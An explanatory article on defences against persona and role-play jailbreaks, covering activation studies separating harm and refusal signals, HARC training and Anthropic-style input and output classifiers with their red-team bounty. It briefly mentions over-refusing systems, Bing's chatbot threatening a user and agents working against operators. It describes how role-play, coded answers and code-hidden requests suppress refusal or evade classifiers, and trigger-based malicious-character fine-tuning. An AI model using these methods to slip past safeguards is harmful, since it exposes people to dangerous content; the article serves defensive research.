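# Persona-agnostic safeguards against elicited harmful behavior in AI models

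## What is a persona-agnostic safeguard?

A persona-agnostic safeguard is a defence that assesses or alters the harmful content an AI model produces and should work whichever character the model is presenting. Developers want such defences because a language model can speak as many characters, and one may answer a request that another refuses. Some of these safeguards are separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Others work inside the model, by reading its internal state or by changing the model to disrupt harmful output as it is generated.

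### Language models and their characters

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write these probabilities as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To generate an answer, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

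The model itself is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, called weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each token as text passes through the layers, so they change with every prompt.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

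During pre-training, a model learns to imitate a huge number of characters, because predicting a novel or an interview well requires predicting what the people in it would say. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats a chat as a script in which the model writes the lines of one character, the assistant, and post-training as refining that character. A user's prompt can set up a different character. "Persona" here means either the trained default or the character set up by the prompt.

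A model can shift away from its default assistant persona. For Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers recorded the activations of three models as each played 275 characters. The characters differed most along a line running from assistant-like roles, such as consultant, to figures such as ghosts. The paper describes a model's position on this line as "somewhat fragile" because deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can shift it.

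### One request, asked twice

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to purify a restricted chemical. The model declines because it was trained to refuse such requests. The user then sets up a story and has the model speak as an expert chemist in it. The most likely next words are now what such an expert would say, so the model may answer.

That second attempt is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give harmful output its safeguards should prevent. A model can be much more likely to comply with a disguised request than a plain one. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences against them, tested two small models with no added defence. Both gave harmful help on fewer than 4% of harmful prompts asked without a jailbreak. On a different set of prompts, run through nine published attacks, the undefended system gave harmful help 34% of the time on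 average.

Jailbreaks also usually combine role-play with other techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled the jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, from 67 building blocks. One is a persona set by the prompt, while others encode the request or invoke a false authority. A safeguard would be of little use if it caught a harmful chemistry request made through a chemist persona but missed the same request disguised another way.

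### Four places where a defence can act

Mia and colleagues sort the defences that protect the model itself into four groups: training, input, internal state and output. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a paper on defending small models, uses nearly the same groups but bases them on when each defence acts: during training, or before, during or after the model generates an answer. The chemist's request passes through all four points.

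- The weights come first, because developers change them before anyone asks anything. Refusal training acts here. So does a circuit breaker, which disrupts the model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful content. Mia and colleagues warn that protection of this kind can weaken against attacks that the training did not cover.
- At the prompt, an input classifier (a separate model) scores the user's text before the main model replies. The story has changed the wrapping, but the question about the chemical is still in there to find. A check on the user's first message alone misses anything that arrives later, for instance from a web page the model retrieves.
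- While the model computes the chemist's reply, a linear probe can read its activations. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, which developers train to detect a property such as harmful content. It needs access to the model's internals, and a probe fitted to one model may not transfer to another.
- At the answer, an output classifier scores the reply alone, and an exchange classifier scores it together with the prompt. Either can stop the text before the user has all of it. Neither can take back an action, such as a tool call, that the model completed earlier.

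A defence can act in one of these places and still depend on the model's persona. Refusal training shapes how the assistant persona behaves, and Anthropic found that harmful answers became more likely as models moved away from that persona, though only with some other personas. Its researchers roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by holding activations within the range typical of the assistant, but this method works by keeping the model in its usual character. A classifier that scores the answer of a model playing a chemist is persona-agnostic, because it acts on the chemistry in the answer and does not try to change the persona.

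### Thresholds and errors

A classifier scores each exchange, and whoever deploys it sets a threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. A false positive is a harmless exchange that gets blocked, such as a student's homework question about solvents, and a false negative is a harmful exchange that gets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

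At the extreme, this gives a perfect score to a useless system that refuses everything. Two of the 16 defences that Mia and colleagues compared blocked all 200 harmful prompts in one test set, but also refused all 250 of the harmless ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built input and output classifiers to guard Anthropic's Claude models. To manage the trade-off between catching jailbreaks and raising false positives, they first set limits on false positives. They then tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one public set of multi-turn conversations, for example, the false-positive rate could be no more than half a percentage point above that of the unguarded system.

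### Counting successful attacks

Developers estimate false negatives largely through red-teaming, authorised attempts to break a system to measure and repair its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues did this through a bounty programme, inviting 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offering up to $15,000 per report.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. Mia and colleagues define it as FN / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of harmful requests that got harmful help and TP is the number that the system refused or handled safely. The rate therefore depends on how each response is classified. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the person or program that classifies responses a judge. The judge takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 if the attack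 succeeded or 0 if it failed.

They argue that many comparisons between published jailbreak success rates are worthless. In a clinical trial, nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Yet readers compare jailbreak studies even when one scores a single attempt per request and another scores the best of several. A fair comparison requires that both rates estimate comparable things and that the judge tracks the intended criterion for harm. Rates from different laboratories, such as 5% and 10%, may meet neither condition.

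Much of the testing concerns universal jailbreaks, single reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The cut-off varies between papers. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries. The successor to that work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), refers to a majority of target queries, and Timm and colleagues set the cut-off at 75%.

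The reason for the focus is that a novice attempting something complicated needs help at many points and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues model such a project as a chain of independent steps. If the chance of getting a detailed answer is 60% at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is about 0.6%. If it is 95% at each step, the chance for all ten is about 60%. Real steps are not independent and a determined person can retry, so these numbers only illustrate why a method that elicits answers nearly every time is much more dangerous than one that often does.

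### Grading answers with a rubric

Judging a single answer is harder than it sounds. A long reply on purification may hold nothing beyond a school textbook, while one that opens with an apology may go on to give the whole procedure. Rubric grading replaces the overall impression with a count of technical detail. In the version that Sharma and colleagues used, it goes like this:

1. Researchers put the forbidden question to a "helpful-only" model, one that developers have trained to be helpful without training it to avoid harm, and collect its answers.
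2. A language model turns the key information in those answers into a rubric for that question.
3. A grading model checks the answer under test against the rubric and awards points for matches.
4. Researchers compare the total with the average score of the unguarded model.

For the bounty, an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half the unguarded helpful-only model's average on that question, so five points were enough if the model averaged ten. Cunningham and colleagues kept this rule. Timm and colleagues also set the rubric threshold at one half, counting only the harmful items, but they require two further graders to agree that the answer complies with the request and stays on the attacker's topic.

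No rubric item depends on who is speaking, so the fictional chemist earns the same points as the assistant would for the same facts. The language of the answer need not affect the score either. In a worked example from Sharma and colleagues, an answer in French still receives 6 points out of 12.

The bounty hunters found weaknesses in the method. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long outputs that gained points through volume, or on rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. Grading with a rubric can also show that a detail is present, but not that it would work in practice. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly assess accuracy.

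Graders also make false positives and false negatives, which are easy to confuse with the safeguard's. A grader's false positive is a harmless answer it marks as a successful jailbreak, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that such errors directly inflate the attack success rate. Timm and colleagues checked their graders against human labels on 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were, so their count of jailbreaks is probably too low.

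### Why it need not matter who is speaking

Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a jailbroken model gives out dangerous information in character, this shows that the underlying model can support a nasty character, not that it has an agenda of its own. In their words, it is "role-play all the way down". However, they were writing about models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how post-training affects their account. Anthropic also leaves open whether post-training gives a model goals beyond those of the characters it simulates.

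Someone building a safeguard against dangerous instructions can leave this dispute unsettled. The reasoning runs:

1. The harm of a dangerous answer lies in what it lets a reader do.
2. A reader can use the answer whichever character "said" it.
3. A safeguard against that harm has only to keep the content from forming or from reaching the reader.
4. So the safeguard need not establish whether the character shows the model's true nature.

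The first premise is strong for technical instructions but weaker elsewhere. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it loved them. The same lines would have hurt nobody in a film script that the user had asked for. The harm of threats and manipulation depends partly on who is addressing whom, so the argument fits weapons and cyberattacks best.

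The second premise still holds when a fictional chemist gives out made-up chemistry, as will sometimes happen, because the content is then different and a good judge of content should score it differently. The premise is stronger when the model can act as well as write. An agent with access to email or a bank account has real effects in any role. As *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) puts it, "Real emails are sent, real items are purchased."

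The third premise sets a goal, and only testing can show whether a particular classifier or probe meets it. A filter could in principle ignore sincerity and still be worse at detecting the chemistry when the model explains it in a pirate's voice.

The argument also covers just one family of risks. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, where a person uses a model to cause harm, from malfunctions, which include loss of control. A model that worked against its operators while running as an agent might never write a forbidden sentence, and there might be no malicious user to stop, so the model's own dispositions matter a great deal. A filter for chemical-weapons content doesn't measure how readily the model falls into a hostile role or what it does there. Those questions may be more useful than whether the hostile character is authentic, since Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent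 merely role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat.

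## Does a model still recognise harm while it plays a character?

Open models whose internals researchers have examined often still recognise harm while playing a character. When role-play gets one of these models to answer a dangerous request, its activations while processing the request still resemble those for other dangerous requests, but the model doesn't refuse as it usually would. Some other disguises remove this resemblance as well as preventing refusal, so a safeguard that monitors activations will miss some dangerous requests.

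Here, recognising harm means only that a model's activations differ consistently and measurably between harmful and harmless requests. Refusing means declining the request. A model can do either without the other. It may explain how to purify a restricted chemical even though its activations resemble those for harmful requests, or refuse a harmless question about how to kill a Python script.

### Early explanations

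Attackers were already using persona prompts in 2023, when Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues described jailbreaks built on them under the name "persona modulation". The attacks needed no access to a model's internals and could transfer between models.

Also in 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* traced some jailbreaks to competing training goals. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals conflict when a user tells the model to stay in character as an expert chemist.

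This explains why the model might fail to refuse, but not what happens to the harm signal when it does. The story may make the request look harmless to the model, or the model may still register the request as harmful and answer anyway. In the second case, a safeguard could read the signal and act on it.

### Harm and refusal sit in different places

Chat software puts each user's message into a template, in which a few tokens after the message mark where the answer should begin. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed those tokens in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the request and just before the answer.

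They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The models' mistakes were the useful cases. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So activations at the end of the instruction mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mostly reflect whether the model is about to accept or refuse it.

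To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They computed the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction:

v_harm = (average activations for harmful instructions) − (average activations for harmless instructions)

A separate refusal direction came from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

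Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not use refusals alone to tell whether the directions had different effects. They instead asked the model whether a user's prompt could cause harm, and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless prompt, such as one about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

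The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm, because "No" is also a way of refusing, and a push towards refusal would produce it whatever the model had registered about harm. When a reader raised a version of this problem under Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, they replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, because a push towards refusal would not produce "Certainly".

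Zhao and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks that used added strings of text, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them, so those jailbreaks weakened only refusal.

### Taking role-play apart

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports that role-play is one of the methods that can do this. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts that placed a request in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise or a historical case study. They put 920 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, into each prompt. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request, with the same topic and format.

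The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, all small and open. When asked plainly, they refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. Under role-play, they refused 0% to 10%, averaged over the four prompts.

To follow the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this for plain requests, which gave a reference contrast r, and again under role-play, which gave a contrast δ. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

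ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong under role-play as without it, and a score of 0 means no contrast along that direction remains.

In the three models that allowed a full comparison, AdvBench requests where role-play had overturned a refusal scored 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers at the request. The score fell to between 0.09 and 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model kept refusing despite the role-play, the score was about the same at the request but higher at those tokens, at 0.26 to 0.30. Results on HarmBench were similar. Qwen3 never refused under role-play, so it could not be compared in this way. Chowdhury and colleagues call the weakening of the score between request and answer "safety-relay attenuation".

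Part of the result follows from the fact that these models process text from left to right, so text after a request cannot change the activations at the request. The persona and scenario came before the request and could have weakened the harm signal there, but the instructions at the end of each role-play prompt came after it and could not.

The comparison also had a flaw, because for three of the models the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same gap, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

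The persona alone did little. In a separate experiment, which kept the system-message policy fixed, the researchers tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, and the remaining answers were neither harmful help nor refusals:

| Added to the harmful request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
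| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Adding a persona to a bare request increased harmful help by less than four percentage points, but adding the same persona to a scenario increased it by 31 points. Much of the effect of so-called persona jailbreaks may therefore come from the text around the persona.

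The grading is a weak point because language models graded the answers, marking about 16% of them as uncertain, and no representative human audit checked the labels. Even if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, combining the scenario with the closing instructions would still increase harmful help. But the uncertain labels leave open whether adding a persona to those two would increase or reduce it further.

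### Putting refusal back

To test whether a weak harm signal causes a model not to refuse, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the start of the answer and left the prompt unchanged. In an exploratory test, they added back the part of the harm contrast that role-play had removed. With the best settings, Llama refused every harmful request that role-play had got it to answer. Removing the contrast from harmful requests without role-play made refusals less common. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5 failed to refuse 96.8% of the requests it would normally have refused.

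Those results are best cases, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. The edits also didn't work in every case. In Qwen3, restoring the contrast increased refusals by 99 percentage points for the red-team prompt but only 0.2 points for the military one.

A more careful test used requests that had not been used to build the edits, although most of the Llama requests had appeared in earlier analyses. This time the researchers shifted activations towards what they would have been without the scenario. Without a persona in the prompt, harmful help fell by 72 points in Gemma, 55 in Llama, 37 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Qwen3. With a persona, the results were less consistent. The same kind of edit reduced harmful help by 68 points in Gemma but only 14 in Llama, and did not reduce it in Qwen3.

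The edit also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edited Gemma would refuse nearly everything in that setting. The edit behaved more like a general push towards refusal than a repair of the link between harm and refusal.

In Llama, the researchers traced part of the effect to three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing these heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario reduced harmful help by 56 points (95% interval 50 to 63). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not produce the same reduction. The reverse swap, which put the heads' outputs from the scenario into a prompt without it, increased harmful help by only 20 points, so the heads account for part of the effect but not all of it.

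Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which models complied with harmful requests under role-play although their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risk. In Chowdhury and colleagues' own tests, letting Qwen3 reason before it answered made little difference, as it gave harmful help on 92% of AdvBench role-play prompts with reasoning and 97% without.

### Disguises that hide the harm

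Less encouragingly, the earlier paper *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably suppressed the harmfulness signal in most of the models it considered. If every jailbreak did this, a detector that reads the signal would fail when it was needed.

The type of jailbreak seems to explain much of the disagreement. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three kinds of attack:

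- An attack that gives the model a persona left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal.
- An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both, so the prompts looked nearly harmless to the model.

The persona result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues, and the other two results fit the 2024 finding. But the rewriting attack is hard to explain simply. Its successful prompts got harmful answers while the refusal signal was active, so that signal cannot by itself determine whether a model refuses.

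Chua and colleagues also measured activations during the answer. Once the model was producing harmful text, both signals returned strongly under the persona and rewriting attacks, but only weakly under the code attack. The model had already started to comply by then, and the late signals did not stop it. A separate monitor could still use them to catch a request that had looked innocent at first.

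### Tying refusal to the harm signal

If role-play separates the two signals, a developer might train the model so that they rise together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this with a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the harm and refusal directions, and m is a target. The penalty is zero only when both are at least m. For harmless prompts, a matching penalty applies when either is above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch requests whose harm emerges late. The training also rewards explicit refusals of harmful requests and discourages changes to the model's harmless answers.

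Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. The success rate of the attack closest to role-play, which uses fictional scenarios, fell to 1% on both models. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming wording, Llama's false refusals fell from 11% to 3.5%, though they rose slightly on a second test set.

The code attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Coupling strengthens an existing harm signal, and this attack leaves almost none to strengthen. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works, so the low success rates cover only existing attacks.

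### Characters that last

The findings above concern short exchanges. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven models through conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and also ran without a persona. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and inserted test questions there, including safe and unsafe ones from XSTest.

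At the start of a conversation, having a persona made models worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. They were more likely than models without a persona to answer unsafe questions and to refuse safe ones, even though the characters were not written as attacks. As the conversations went on, they refused more unsafe questions, moving towards the refusal rate of models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a violent question in character at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

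Safety probably improved because the models drifted out of character. Ratings of how well they stayed in character fell over time, most of all in conversations about practical tasks, and by the last round there were 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from ordinary ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used scripted questions about ordinary topics, so the result may not hold for a user who keeps steering the model back into character.

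Training can make a character last much longer. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance in a malicious character. They trained other copies on incorrect advice with no particular character. The malicious-character models became far more likely to express harmful intent, even on unrelated topics, while the incorrect-advice models scored near zero for harmful intent. The malicious-character models also kept almost all their general knowledge, so the change was not a side effect of general damage to the models.

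Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that contained a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, so testing them in their usual persona would miss the problem. The researchers also report that prompts that matched a trained character made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, and they argue that filtering outputs and training refusals may not be enough if nothing constrains the character itself.

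A malicious character would be especially hard to detect internally if training a model to play it also erased the model's harm signal. In the closest evidence, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harm signal. This is reassuring, but the finding may not carry over to models trained to be malicious rather than to comply.

### Can a safeguard rely on the signal?

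If a harm signal remains under role-play, a detector can read it, for instance with a linear probe. Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. It caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks of Qwen2 and missed the other quarter, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, caught 17.8%. Jiao, Liu and colleagues built a harm detector from neurons across a model's layers in *LLM Safety From Within*.

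The role-play results are limited evidence about detection, because Chowdhury and colleagues compared averages over many requests. They caution that their measurements do not show how much information about harm a detector could recover. A detector has to judge one prompt at a time, and many individual prompts from two groups can overlap even when the groups' averages clearly differ.

The signal also varied with the role. On AdvBench, across the four models, the score at the request was 0.82 to 0.89 for the historical case study but 0.66 to 0.77 for the military briefing. All four prompts cast the model as some kind of security professional, so a wider range of characters might well produce a wider range of scores.

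Differences between model families look smaller so far. Chowdhury and colleagues found similar scores in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five families. They also applied HARC to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Both studies used open models, so closed models such as Claude or GPT may behave differently.

The kind of harm may matter more. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction can change between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A detector trained on requests about weapons could therefore be poor at spotting fraud, even if the model separates both from harmless requests. Its training examples would have to cover each kind of harm it should catch. For disguised requests, Chua and colleagues similarly suggest including obfuscated prompts when computing the directions,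 but they leave testing this to future work.

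## How do classifiers on prompts and answers work?

Classifiers on prompts and answers work on text alone, so they do not depend on whether the main model's activations still carry a harm signal. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built around Claude, an exchange goes through these steps:

1. A user sends a prompt. The input classifier scores it together with the rest of the conversation and any system prompt, the standing instructions that can give a model its role.
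2. If the score is above the input threshold, the system blocks the prompt.
3. Otherwise the main model begins to answer, and the output classifier gives a new score after every token.
4. If that score rises above the output threshold, the software stops the answer there.

Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. A user can disguise a prompt's purpose in many ways, but a useful answer normally has to state the dangerous facts, where the output classifier can detect them. The output classifier fails if the user has arranged for the model to answer in coded language. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that would set up coded communication or make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the prompt.

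### Writing the rules

The developers start with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One version of Sharma and colleagues' system covered only chemical weapons. Its forbidden list included acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

The permitted list is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and other harmless topics, such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The classifier should let those through and leave them to the main model's refusal training. A Constitutional Classifier therefore detects harm in only one subject, and covering another danger requires writing a new constitution.

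Some permitted entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and getting access to a college laboratory, look deliberately close to forbidden ones. They probably keep the classifier from treating a word like "purification" as a sign of harm in itself. Adding training examples based on the permitted list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help with this because a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones can run at a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests.

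A bakery with a customer chatbot can serve as a harmless example. The bakery wants to keep its ginger biscuit recipe secret, so its constitution forbids the ingredients, quantities and baking times of that biscuit. It permits other recipes, the history of ginger biscuits and anything unrelated to baking.

### Making the training examples

Training a classifier requires many labelled examples, but real conversations about chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model write synthetic ones. They used a helpful-only model because a model with refusal training would decline much of the work.

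The helpful-only model wrote questions for the entries on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. For the bakery, one question might be how much ginger goes into the biscuits, with one answer giving the amount and another describing the taste. A second language model then filtered out accidental refusals so that they wouldn't enter the training data as examples of harmful text.

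The researchers then augmented the data by rewriting the examples in ways that keep their meaning. They translated them, paraphrased them, varied the system prompt, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and combined these changes. The bakery's question might be translated into French, or put in a scene where a ship's cook passes on the recipe. The label stays the same each time, which is probably how the classifier learns to ignore personas, if it does. Robustness generally improved with more kinds of rewriting, and it also improved with more training data and larger classifiers.

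To limit false positives, the researchers added a pool of harmless queries from outside contractors, without using customers' conversations. Early experiments also suggested that they could fix specific mistakes. For example, if a classifier blocked too many questions about cleaning products, they could add that topic to the permitted list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

For an early prototype, a language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote examples of new attacks, which improved the classifiers. The researchers left these examples out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

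### Training the two classifiers

The input classifier works by completing a sentence. Software inserts the conversation into fixed instructions that end with "The dialog was", and the classifier is trained to predict one ending for harmful conversations and another for harmless ones.

The instructions mention "fictional roleplay" as a possible disguise, so the developers did not rely entirely on the training examples to handle personas. The instructions also require the classifier to flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the encoded content. This rule could block a student who wanted to practise a classroom cipher with the chatbot.

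The output classifier has to give a score at every token, so Sharma and colleagues gave it a value head instead of having it complete a sentence. A value head is a small layer that turns the classifier's activations at each token into a number between 0 and 1. Completing a sentence was more accurate in their tests, but the value head made it simpler to score an answer while the main model was still writing it.

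The training penalty for an answer of T tokens is

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ L_BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 … T

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the score after token t. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it helps prevent overfitting.

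The label y describes the whole answer, but the penalty applies at every token. Training therefore favours a high score as soon as the text shows that the answer will probably be harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous yet.

In use, the software cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so what counts is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. The researchers blended the two:

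score = (1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁ … pₜ)

They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

The later versions of both classifiers started from a model that had only been pre-trained. Post-trained models did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader definition of harm. Such a model might classify all discussion of explosives as harmful, although the constitution forbids only a small part of it.

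### Stopping an answer midway

In the bakery example, a customer asks the chatbot to play a ship's cook who knows the secret recipe. The input classifier scores the prompt 0.4, below the 0.7 threshold used for both classifiers, so the prompt passes and the model starts to answer in character. The numbers here are invented, and the table groups words together, although a real system would score each token.

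| Next words of the answer | Score | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Come in out of the rain, lad," | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "and I'll show you our biscuits." | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Some cooks swear by treacle," | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| "but the bakery's secret is to add" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "two spoons of" | 0.83 | 0.83 |

At 0.83 the score is over the threshold, so the software stops the answer before the customer sees which ingredient the two spoons refer to. However, the text in the earlier rows has already appeared on the screen, and a slower classifier would have let the ingredient through as well.

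Sharma and colleagues used 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts to measure how often streaming releases harmful detail before the classifier stops an answer. The chemical-weapons system blocked 96.7% of them when given the whole answer. The researchers then took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut them off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. A language model classified 117 of the shortened answers as already harmful, about 1.2% of all attempts.

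The software around a classifier can also fail. In tests of the prototype, one attack seemed to get answers to every question because a programming error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Red-teaming the prototype

The bounty programme described earlier tested this prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both the classifiers and the model they guarded were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They estimated 4,720 hours of work from usage logs and the participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that interval.

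The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had counted. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

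Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought an attack on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. How serious such gaps are depends on how many steps the task has, as in the chain described earlier. Sharma and colleagues assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. On generous assumptions, their best attacker gets full detail at 60% of steps and half detail at the rest. That gives the attacker a 77% chance of completing each step, compared with 95% for someone using an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the whole task falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%. Over two steps, it falls only from 90% to 59%, so Willison's objection is strong for any harm that needs just a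 few answers.

The researchers also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts through different versions of the system. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16%, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was low, probably because many participants had reworded their questions.

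The prototype was impractical for ordinary users because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Attacks are much easier to block when a system refuses that much, so the bounty result does not show what a usable version could withstand.

### The later version

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers with a longer permitted list, more training data and recalibrated thresholds. They used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a base, which reduced the computation needed. They mainly tested the chemical-weapons version, using it to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

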